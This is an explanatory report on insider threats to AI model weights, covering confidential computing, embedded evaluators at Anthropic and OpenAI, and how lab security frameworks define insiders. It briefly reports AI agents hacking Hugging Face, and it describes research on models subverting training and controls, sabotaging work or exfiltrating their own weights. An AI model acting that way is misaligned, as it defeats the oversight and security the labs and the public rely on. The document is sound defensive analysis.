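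The law covers "direct or indirect access", and the word "indirect" matters most for deciding who is an insider. The escort had the clearance, the account and the authorized access, but typed commands written by the engineer, who had none of these. A test based only on direct access would count the escort as an insider and miss the engineer. A lab that asks its cloud provider for a list of people with access to its machines could get one that names the escorts but omits the engineers who direct them.

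### Customer approval and machines without a login

Cloud companies have tried to limit what their own staff can do. The simplest measure is to require the customer's approval before an engineer can see the customer's content to solve a problem. Microsoft sells this feature as Customer Lockbox, and Google sells it as Access Approval. The engineer has to give a reason, and someone at the customer accepts or refuses the request. Approved access ends after a set time.

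This gives a lab a record and a veto, but whoever approves the request is in a position like the escort's, because they can read the stated reason but don't know what the engineer will do once inside. Both companies also make exceptions, for example in some emergencies. The review that Microsoft cited in the escort case was even weaker for the customer, because a Microsoft employee carried it out.

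A second approach is to build machines that have no login for the provider's staff. Amazon designed its Nitro System, the hardware and software under its rented machines, to prevent operators from reaching customers' data. Amazon promises this in its service terms, and the security firm NCC Group reviewed the design in 2023. Administrators can still send the machines a limited set of commands. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that outsiders usually struggle to check such a promise, and that a provider may also need to restrict how its staff use the control plane.

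Such a design helps protect against a curious or bribed administrator. It offers less protection against the engineers who write and release the provider's software, because they could add a login in the next version.

### Confidential computing, step by step

With confidential computing, the lab no longer has to take the provider's word for what software is running. It keeps the key to its weights and releases it only to a machine that can prove what it is running. The protected area where the machine then decrypts the weights is called an enclave. In outline, the reference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic works like this:

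1. The lab encrypts the weights with a data key, then encrypts that key with another one held on a key server. It can now leave the encrypted weights in the provider's ordinary storage.
2. The lab and the provider agree on a program that will load and run the model. The program contains no secrets, so both can inspect it. They compute its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character.
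3. As the machine starts, its hardware records a hash of each layer of software, from the start-up code to the loading program. Engineers call this a measured start-up.
4. The loading program creates a new pair of keys, one public and one private, and the private key never leaves the enclave. The hardware puts the public key and the recorded hashes into a document and signs it. This signed document is the attestation.
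5. The key server checks the signature and compares the hashes with the ones the lab approved. If they match, it encrypts the data key with the enclave's public key and sends it back. The host passes the message along but cannot open it.
6. The program decrypts the weights inside the enclave. The processor encrypts what it writes to the machine's memory, so an administrator who reads that memory through the hypervisor gets scrambled data.
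7. The program sends the weights to the AI processors through an encrypted channel. They decrypt the weights into their own private memory and turn off debugging functions that could reveal them.

If the cloud administrator (F) changes the loading program to also save the decrypted weights to a disk, the program's hash changes and the key server won't release the key. If he leaves the program alone and copies the weights from storage, he gets a terabyte of encrypted data. Intercepting the reply in step five doesn't help him, because only the enclave has the private key that decrypts it.

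The last step became practical only recently. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), from a Stanford University group, describes the H100 as the first graphics processor to support confidential computing. In the group's setup, the central processor needs protection too, because it also handles the weights and the user's text. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* notes that protecting only the central processor leaves the weights exposed in the graphics processor's memory. An AI processor without its own protection can be attached to an enclave on the central processor, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this is "not airtight", partly because the weights then travel between the two unencrypted.

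### Who must still be trusted

Confidential computing removes some people from the list of those who could read the weights, and makes others on it more important.

The chip maker comes first because attestation depends on the signing key in the hardware. Someone who stole that key could forge an attestation for a safe machine that did not exist. The firmware signer matters for a similar reason. A lab can refuse firmware versions it has not approved, but if the manufacturer keeps the code secret, the lab has to approve versions without inspecting them. Amazon and Google also design much of the hardware in their own data centers, including AI processors. If a lab distrusts Amazon, an attestation signed by Amazon's hardware about a machine in Amazon's data center gives it less assurance than one signed by an independent manufacturer's hardware.

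Whoever runs the key server can defeat the scheme by changing the rule about which machines may have the key. The easiest choice for a lab is the provider's own key service, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the provider "essentially has access to it". An attacker who took over the lab's administrator account would also need only one edit to get permission to decrypt the weights. A lab can run its own key server instead, but must then build and defend it. For especially dangerous models, their paper suggests keeping the server offline except when a machine needs the key.

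The lab also has to trust the people who write and compile the loading program. The provider could add an extra function while compiling clean source code. The lab could do the same, which would worry users whose data passes through the program. One solution is for each party to compile the same source separately and check that the results are identical. The lab also has to revoke approval for old versions, just as it would revoke a former employee's token. If it replaces a flawed version but forgets to remove the old hash from the approved list, an attacker can start that version, exploit the flaw and get the weights.

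NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* describes protection meant to keep weights and keys from anyone with privileged access to the host, storage, network or data center, including support staff. The protection does not cover flaws in the model-running software, a dishonest administrator of the key release, physical attacks, or side channels (signals such as timing or power use that reveal what a chip is processing). The operator also "stays trusted for availability", because encryption cannot stop someone from switching a machine off.

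### The technician and physical attacks

In 2025, researchers with physical access to servers defeated the memory protections that confidential computing depends on. Intel and AMD replied that their products were not designed to stop such physical attacks, and NVIDIA has a similar exclusion. The makers had described their products accurately, but a lab that buys confidential computing to keep the provider's staff away from its weights may not realize that these exclusions include physical attacks by staff who work beside the machines.

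Unlike the administrator, the data-center technician (G) opens machines as part of her job. She also has a good excuse for taking one offline, so a brief outage may not arouse suspicion. A successful attack could give her access to more than she can read from one processor. If she extracted a signing key from one machine and used it to forge an attestation, the key server might release the key to the entire encrypted model.

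The technician would need skill, equipment and time, and probably help from someone outside. A lab can make this harder by using its contract with the operator to require locked racks, cameras, two people present whenever someone opens a machine, and the destruction of failed drives on site. The lab could also remove a machine from its approved list during repairs and inspect it before relisting it. If the technician works for the operator's maintenance company, the operator has to include these terms in its contract with that company.

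Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2024 RAND report that defines five levels of security for model weights. The top two levels are meant to withstand attackers such as state-sponsored groups, and for these RAND recommends enclaves that resist physical attacks. If a manufacturer excludes physical attacks from the threats its product is designed to stop, the product needs guards and locks around it to meet that standard.

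The table shows how confidential computing changes the risk from each role, assuming that it works as designed.

| Role | What the person loses | What the person can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Support engineer | Memory dumps with readable weights | See settings, and anything the lab's software writes to shared logs |
| Host administrator | The ability to read weights in memory | Shut machines down, and observe how heavily the lab uses them |
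| Data-center technician | Little, if the lab already encrypts its drives | Unplug machines or attack them physically |
| Firmware signer | Almost nothing | Sign a malicious update |
| Field engineer | Ordinary debugging tools | Attack machines physically, with expert knowledge |

The definitions left open whether the administrator had the lab's permission to read its data. If the lab encrypts the weights and withholds the key from him, it has plainly not given permission. He is then an outsider to the weights, though still an insider to the machines, which he can switch off.

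### How far labs use these protections

There is little public evidence that leading labs protect their weights from hosts in this way. In 2025 Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* described the company as "researching and building" the technology, and gave the security of model weights as one of two main reasons to adopt it. Anthropic's paper with Pattern Labs describes a design but does not report how many of the company's machines follow it. It also covers only running finished models. During training, the weights usually exist in readable form outside any enclave, where a thief could take them.

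In 2024 OpenAI called for AI processors that keep model weights encrypted until they reach the chip. In November 2025 Google announced Private AI Compute, which handles some Gemini requests in protected hardware so that even Google's staff cannot read them. Cohere's encrypted product aims to hide customers' prompts and the model's responses, even from Cohere. Both products are meant to protect users' data from the AI company, whereas a lab that rents hardware from a competitor needs to protect its weights from the host.

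NVIDIA has proposed a design in which a lab would keep exclusive control of its weights even when the model runs on a customer's premises. This design would help labs sell to companies that refuse to send their data to a cloud, so labs have both a commercial and a security reason to adopt confidential computing.

A lab such as Anthropic also has to make the protection work on several families of chips, because it runs the same models on hardware from Amazon, Google, NVIDIA and AMD. Each family needs its own attestation checks and approved list. Until a lab has finished this work everywhere, an administrator at one host may be able to read in full the same weights that are protected at another.

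## Outside evaluators working within AI labs

A lab encrypts its weights to keep them from the people who run its rented machines, but it shows an embedded evaluator (H) confidential material so that he can judge the lab and tell other people what he thinks of it. Older definitions of an insider don't account for this purpose, because they are based on the idea that people get access in order to work for the organization, as staff and suppliers do.

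### Evaluation at arm's length

Until 2026, AI developers mostly dealt with evaluators as suppliers. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces parts of the company's contracts, which call the evaluator "Supplier". Results from testing an unreleased model counted as OpenAI's confidential information, and every publication needed OpenAI's written approval. One excerpt ends the duty of secrecy after two years, except for trade secrets, which stay protected while they remain secret. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and that payment never depended on the results.

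METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, had similarly limited access when it reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports in 2025. It relied on internal documents that Anthropic shared, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. Evaluators in this period had to keep information confidential, as insiders do, but had little of the access that insiders have.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a finished model comes too late. A model can do serious damage while a company is still using it internally, long before release. The risk also depends on how the company monitors its models, which an evaluator cannot learn by questioning the final version. Apollo's main example is the July 2026 incident in which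 OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development than outsiders usually begin testing. Apollo concludes that evaluators need the same access as employees.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised the same.

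### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that a METR team had started working under these terms. Anthropic gave the team's six members company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). That is a better standard than the average employee's access, since an employee at a lab that compartmentalizes its work may see very little outside one project.

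Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic reasons that it cannot show the public everything because some information would help malicious actors or competitors. It therefore shows evaluators the evidence and has them publish their conclusions. It also says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially.

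Anthropic likened the METR team to resident bank examiners, government employees who work inside the largest banks, but examiners have legal powers that METR lacks. A US bank cannot refuse or remove its examiners, and their agency can order it to change its practices. The government also treats the examiners' findings as its own property, so the bank generally may not publish them. METR can publish, which examiners generally cannot, but it cannot order changes, and Anthropic can withdraw the access it granted. METR therefore has to rely on publicity rather than legal authority for its influence.

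Legal powers do not guarantee independence. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York placed Carmen Segarra at Goldman Sachs, and she secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings. She said her superiors fired her in 2012 because she would not soften a finding about Goldman's policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied this, and a judge dismissed her lawsuit.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

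OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations on November 16, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has its own subject.

Apollo Research will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months, according to its 2026 paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*. The team will look for subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine its own training or the controls on it. They want to know whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether anyone reading a model's reasoning would notice it.

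METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR can sample saved versions of the model and monitoring records from that run, and it sets its own priorities within the agreed limits. The two organizations have also provisionally agreed on a test of OpenAI's monitoring.

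Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He has a point, because a firm that helps a lab's engineers fix their training runs is closer to a contractor than to an auditor, even if OpenAI calls both kinds of firm assessors.

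Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms in the most detail. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behavior. Its staff can use a handful of models, at least one of them internal, and read the models' raw reasoning, selected internal tests, past transcripts and safety documents. They can ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether to provide it. OpenAI must approve each person and can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. It provides the devices, workspace and computing power, but Transluce takes no payment.

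OpenAI's protocols also cover conflict disclosures and cool-off periods. In a conflict disclosure, a person typically reports ties such as shares in a rival or a spouse who works at the lab. A cool-off period makes a person wait before changing roles, for example before taking a job at a lab they evaluated. American rules generally bar senior bank examiners from working for a bank they examined for a year after they leave the agency.

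| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people, ongoing | Six people, four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, six weeks |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's risk-assessment team | Set for each part of the assessment | A few models, selected tests and records |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require narrow ones | OpenAI can request them, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable | OpenAI can request them for non-public information |
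| Further limits on publishing | No veto | Employees' statements need confirmation | No results on internal-only models |
| What the evaluator can reveal about the limits | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it | How redactions and refused confirmations affected the conclusions | Which requests OpenAI declined, and how this affected the conclusions |

Both labs treat evaluators as insiders in terms of equipment. The labs have them work on company machines in company offices, where security staff can see what they do. OpenAI's screening of Transluce's team resembles the vetting of new employees.

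The Apollo terms treat evaluators as outsiders for information they learn in conversation. Apollo cannot publish something an employee told it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions over lunch that a monitoring system was switched off for two days. Apollo would need to find this in the logs or ask OpenAI to confirm it. The rule is sensible because an employee may be mistaken and a formal statement makes the company answerable for its accuracy. But it also lets OpenAI keep a true statement that Apollo cannot establish independently out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo could then report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions.

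Transluce can study an internal model but cannot publish results about it, so its public findings will cover only released models. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report.

### Is this employee-like access?

Critics of OpenAI's program say it falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees. None of the four assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx argued that conversations with employees show evaluators what they are missing. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive.

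OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to other employees and request official statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

The critics are right that outside evaluators have less access than employees. Transluce says its own access is "not comparable" to an employee's. There is a security argument for withholding Slack, since a company's messages contain many secrets unrelated to safety. But employees have Slack, and an evaluator who can only request named documents must already know which ones to ask for.

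An assessment also needs more than access. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, stressed evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if developers ignore their findings.

### What Anthropic redacted

METR's first large assessment under the Anthropic arrangement examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR included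 a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

Anthropic's reason is plausible, because evidence that AI has sped up a lab's research may well show a competitor how to do the same. However, METR also says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were quite uncertain how to combine it. Other experts might have interpreted the evidence differently, but they cannot check it.

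Anthropic reported publicly in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version of the report, which METR could read. Anthropic said there that the estimate was more likely too high than too low, though the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic's public statement was accurate, but only someone who had seen both versions could have pointed out how close the factor was to two.

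The more evidence a lab redacts, the more readers have to rely on the evaluator's independence. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) thinks METR is not independent enough. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges adds that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

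METR does not rely on the labs for its funding. It takes no pay for its assessments, although the labs provide access and free use of their models, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. METR also reports raising commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, so it can risk annoying a lab. But a lab can still revoke its access. If METR fell out with Anthropic, it would keep its funding but lose access to what it studies. Ending the arrangement would also hurt Anthropic, because METR could tell the public, but the decision would still be Anthropic's.

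### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around October 1, 2026, between Altman's promise and the November agreements, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The company alleged that they had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organization, according to The Wall Street Journal, as cited in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI said they had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information" but did not name the organization. Bloomberg reported that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

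The researchers dispute this. They say they never dealt with external parties "outside the mandates of our jobs", according to Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah that sharply criticizes OpenAI. Their individual accounts differ:

- Korbak says he was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face hack.
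- Balesni says he worked with executives and the board on an agreement among AI companies to keep models' reasoning comprehensible. He says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations".
- Wang says she accidentally opened an executive's email, which an IT error had left available to her, and reported it within minutes. If so, her case involves residual access as well as, or instead of, sharing.

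Nobody outside the dispute can say who is right without knowing what they shared and with whom. The two sides could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether there was a leak. For example, an outside investigator might ask how an AI agent reached the internet. A useful answer would describe the company's network, information an attacker would also want. The employee who answers is doing his job if the company has let the investigator in for that question, but otherwise he is disclosing the design of its infrastructure to a stranger.

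This kind of permission also expires. Nolan reports that OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, access for six days after the hack. If the same evaluator asked a follow-up question about the incident on the seventh day, an employee could easily assume that he was still free to answer it.

Whistleblower law probably would not help the three researchers. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research group LawAI, wrote on X that California protects employees who report to the government or within their company, but not those who go to private third parties. An embedded evaluator does not fit clearly into either category of recipient, because he may work inside the company and investigate it but is neither its employee nor a government official. In its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), OpenAI promises not to retaliate against staff who raise concerns in good faith,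 and expects them to use the channels it lists. The researchers' main defense, however, is that dealing with outside groups was part of their work, which makes this a dispute about authorization.

The list of approved employees in Apollo's later terms would prevent some disputes like this one, because staff would know in advance who may talk to Apollo. But a worried employee who isn't on the list cannot properly talk to Apollo's team without OpenAI finding out. After the dismissals, some employees may decide not to approach Apollo.

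### Insider duties and independence

The security case for treating embedded evaluators as insiders is strong. They may see more than most employees do, and they have another employer with its own computers. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models in one and probed METR's infrastructure in the other. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. It now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a leak at METR could expose two competitors, as the breach at Mercor did.

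METR imposes insider controls on its own staff. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes background checks, six levels of confidentiality and practice sessions in which new staff face awkward questions. Only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can see its answers, and they refer to it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda". Staff must not confirm that METR lacks access to a model, because repeated denials would reveal which models it can access.

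Evaluators' need for independence is a reason not to treat them as ordinary insiders. An employer can watch its insiders, tell them what to work on, expect them to protect its interests and dismiss them. An evaluator under those conditions would be of little use to the public. Monitoring alone is a problem, because if an evaluator works on the lab's laptop, the lab can learn what he suspects from his search logs. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators and developers both need privacy, and considers cryptography and special hardware as ways to provide it. For instance, an evaluator who tests a model with secret questions has to keep them from the developer, who could train the model on the answers.

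Much of the conflict goes away if a lab sets separate rules for access, publication and loyalty.

A lab can treat outside evaluators as insiders for access control. It can vet them, give them company devices, log what they do and close their accounts on their last day, as it would for engineers. To protect their independence, the lab should have their logs read by staff who do not answer to the team being assessed, and it should be able to reject evaluators only for listed reasons, such as the three in Transluce's agreement.

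When publishing, an outside evaluator should be treated as an outsider who has promised to keep certain secrets. This works well if the evaluator can state the finding without revealing the secret. For example, an evaluator can report that a monitor missed 30 of 100 planted attacks without explaining how to evade it. The arrangement works badly when the evidence is itself the secret, as in METR's assessment of Anthropic. Sending the full report to another reader helps a little, but Transluce's will go to a committee of the board of OpenAI's own foundation.

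The only loyalty an outside evaluator owes the lab is confidentiality. He may not take its methods to a rival, but he has no duty to protect its reputation. METR has a similar policy. It asks its staff not to comment on labs on the basis of non-public information and discourages sweeping claims about what no lab can yet do, except in official communications. This protects secrets, but it also keeps some well-informed people out of public debate.

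These rules don't settle who decides whether the evaluator comes back. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the six-week pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not finalized the details. Transluce will therefore write its first report while it still needs OpenAI's agreement for the second. A fixed term of several years that the lab could end only for a serious breach would reduce the pressure this creates.

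Under these rules, the embedded evaluator (H) gets a different label depending on what he does:

- If he copies a secret training method to his home computer, the lab has an insider incident. It can cut off his access that day and inform his employer, though it can't dismiss him.
- If he publishes a harsh conclusion and leaves out the protected details, he has done what the lab let him in to do, and its security team should not record a leak.
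- If an employee tells him about an incident that the lab has kept quiet, his agreement decides what he can do next. The employee may be in more danger than he is, because the lab can dismiss her.
- If he buys shares in a company because of what he saw, the temporary-insider rule in *Dirks* fits him poorly, since he did not receive the information solely for the lab's purposes. A prosecutor could argue instead that he deceived the lab or his own employer by misusing their information, as O'Hagan did.
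- If he leaves for a competing lab, he is in the former researcher's position, with a lasting duty of secrecy and perhaps a cool-off period, and he may know the secrets of several labs.

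## Where AI labs' security frameworks draw the line

Frontier labs publish frameworks describing how they will protect a model as it becomes more dangerous. Their security sections usually list the attackers the lab expects to stop, from amateur hackers to foreign intelligence services. These lists generally include employees but often omit contractors, cloud administrators and evaluators. One framework also excludes many employees in a footnote.

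### RAND's five levels

Several frameworks draw on *Securing AI Model Weights*, in which RAND (2024) set out five levels of security after interviewing about 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rules on insiders | Rules on outside firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Basic security training | Few, since the lab relies on its cloud provider's data centers |
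| 2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | Training and access rules, but no defense against insiders as attackers | Review vendors' security |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Background checks for all staff, and screening every six months for those with access to the weights | Keep third-party services away from the weights, and hold suppliers to the lab's own standard |
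| 4 | Most operations by leading state-backed groups | Two tiers of vetting, with stricter checks for those who have direct access | Never let third parties reach the weights or the protected area around them |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervise everyone who enters | Take hardware and software only from the lab itself or an extremely reliable source |

Level 2 already requires guarded data centers and encrypted weights. RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks at that level, but the level's threat model leaves them out, so a lab could meet level 2 and still lose its weights to one dishonest engineer.

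Level 3 deals with that engineer mainly by limiting what authorized people can do. Under one option, researchers can run any code on the machine that holds the weights, but each can take away only one gigabyte of output a month. At that rate, one researcher would need 1,000 months, or 83 years, to steal a one-terabyte model, and fifty working together would need 20 months. RAND also advises labs to assume that a compressed or partial copy a tenth of the size would be enough for a thief, which would cut the group's time to two months. It also suggests capping everyone's combined output, which would stop such a group.

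The experts disagreed about how many people should have any access to the weights. Some thought the weights could not be secure unless a lab cut the number to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. RAND settled on at most 20 people who can copy them.

### Vendors, cleaners and cloud staff

RAND sorts attacks rather than people into nine categories, and people with looser ties to a lab fall under different ones. Bribing an employee comes under "human intelligence". A vendor that holds the lab's data comes under "supply chain attacks". Cleaners and maintenance workers come under "unauthorized physical access", even though RAND notes that they may be authorized to be in the building. In one of its examples, attackers posing as night janitors at a London bank fitted devices that recorded what staff typed.

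The categories matter because different rules apply to them. An employee with access to the weights gets a background check and repeated screening. The data vendor's worker (E) gets neither directly, but her employer must match the lab's security if its staff could reach sensitive material.

The cloud administrator (F) is harder to classify. At RAND's level 3, no third-party service may have access to the weights, but a lab may keep them in a cloud network reserved for sensitive data. Unless the lab uses confidential computing, which RAND requires only from level 4, the provider's administrators may be able to read the weights in memory. These rules are consistent only if "access" means access that the lab grants, not access that the provider has because it owns the machine. For level 4, RAND suspected that standard cloud services could not isolate the weights well enough.

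### Work on the highest level

In 2024 RAND judged level 5 "currently not possible" and thought reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. One of its two proposed designs keeps the weights inside a sealed, tamper-proof device that can run and fine-tune the model but has no way to output the weights. Neither an employee nor a technician could extract them, so it would matter much less whom the lab counted as an insider.

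That device is still a goal for the field. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and elsewhere what the field most needs. A "tamper-proof secure weight module" ranked eighth in importance, and confidential computing for weights, code and data ranked fourth.

Some labs may have struggled to meet much lower levels. RAND rules out storing weights on local devices from level 2 upwards, but the speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, says that developers sometimes still stored them on researchers' hardware and laptops. The speaker expects developers to move the weights into data centers.

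The 2024 levels protect only weights, so they do not cover the former researcher (C), who remembers methods. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added five parallel levels to cover algorithmic secrets like these.

### What Anthropic left out in 2025

Anthropic's third security standard, ASL-3, covers fewer insiders than RAND's third level, despite the similar name. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on May 14, 2025, lists criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate espionage teams and "internal employees" among the attackers that the standard should stop. A footnote to "internal employees" excludes "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders".

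The footnote defines a sophisticated insider by access rather than skill, as someone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. A basic insider has neither persistent nor temporary access. (An engineer who could request access but hasn't fits both definitions.) The standard therefore requires protection against employees who cannot get access to the weights, but not against those who can.

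In its log of changes, Anthropic calls the new wording a minor revision and says the previous version had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". But the new exclusion also covers an engineer with a grudge, access to the weights and no foreign contacts, who fell outside the old one because it required a connection to a state. Eight days after the change, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 as its first model under the standard.

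The policy excludes state programs that specifically target Anthropic because the company expects further testing to confirm that the model "would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm", presumably because such programs already have experts. That reasoning doesn't justify excluding the engineer with a grudge, because if he posts the weights online, every terrorist group and criminal gang on the in-scope list can download them.

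Anthropic still has measures against these insiders, but the footnote removed its commitment that such measures would be enough. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes limits on how fast data can leave the company's systems and a requirement that two people authorize certain actions. Both make theft harder for someone with full access. In October 2024, Anthropic also planned to end persistent high-privilege access to the weights, make staff justify each temporary grant, and plant fake weights as bait.

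It is also unclear whether the cloud administrator (F) counts as an insider. He has persistent access to machines that process the weights, so if he is an insider, he is a sophisticated one and out of scope. If he is an outsider, he may be in scope, especially if a rival's espionage team has recruited him. Anthropic also promised to document how models in a partner's environment would meet the standard. That promise covers the provider's machines but does not settle whether its staff are in scope.

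### What changed in 2026

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and began publishing risk reports on its deployed models. In the first report, it kept the exclusion but explained it more candidly. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) quotes Anthropic as writing that defending against sophisticated insiders "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

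This explanation is better than the one about state programs because the company admits that the danger exists and that it can't yet deal with it. The explanation also gives outsiders something to check in later risk reports. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 8, keeps the risk reports and provides for outside review of them.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

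OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) uses much broader language. In a passage that Delaney and colleagues quote, OpenAI writes that safeguards must withstand "malicious actors (either internal or external)". That phrase covers any malicious actor, but it doesn't help a security team decide whether an agency contractor, or a former employee whose access token still works, is internal or external.

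Google DeepMind takes its security levels from RAND instead of writing its own list of attackers. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.0, September 2025) recommends roughly RAND's level 2 for models that could help people make biological or chemical weapons. Level 2 omits insiders, even though a single leak could put such a model in anyone's hands. The framework recommends level 3 or 4 for models that could greatly speed up AI research. These levels are a recommended minimum, and Google may well do more in practice.

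Google DeepMind and OpenAI also treat the AI model as a possible insider threat. Google DeepMind's framework describes safeguards for internal uses in which a model might undermine human control. A model working as an agent can have the same access as a senior engineer, but a lab can't vet it with a background check.

### The European code and two state laws

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI applies only to companies that sign it. Its safety and security chapter requires them to "protect against insider threats", as Delaney and colleagues quote it. These threats include AI models, which might sabotage the company's work or copy their own weights out of the company.

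The code does not define an insider, but one of its measures indicates who counts as one. Under that measure, signatories should run background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably get, access to the weights of unreleased models or to the systems that control that access. Including people who might get access is sensible because it covers an engineer who could soon request it. The measure excludes a data vendor's workers because they never get access to the weights. Whether it covers a cloud administrator depends on whether a cloud provider's employees count as the lab's contractors.

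California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which has nearly the same text, require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. In California, the framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorized changes or transfers "by internal or external parties". The law lets the developer choose the level of protection, so a framework that openly excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats it covers could still comply.

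SB 53's whistleblower protections are narrower. They cover employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, but not contractors. A lab can therefore vet and monitor the agency contractor (D) like an employee, but those protections would not cover him if he reported a danger.

### A proposal to count people with access

Delaney and colleagues suggest a common format for the reports these rules require on models used inside a company. They define the insider threat as "employees or contractors with privileged access" who misuse, steal or maliciously modify internal models, perhaps with outside help.

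A lab using their format would organize its evidence under three questions:

- Means: how much more harm could an insider do with the internal model than with models already available to the public?
- Motive: how does the lab vet people, and how many has it flagged for concerning behavior?
- Opportunity: who can reach the models, and what would stop or detect misuse?

Under the third question, the lab would give approximate numbers of employees and contractors who can query an internal model, retrain it or access its weights. It would separately count those who can use versions with reduced safety filters. It would send all this to regulators in a confidential annex, because a description of its defenses could help a malicious insider get around them.

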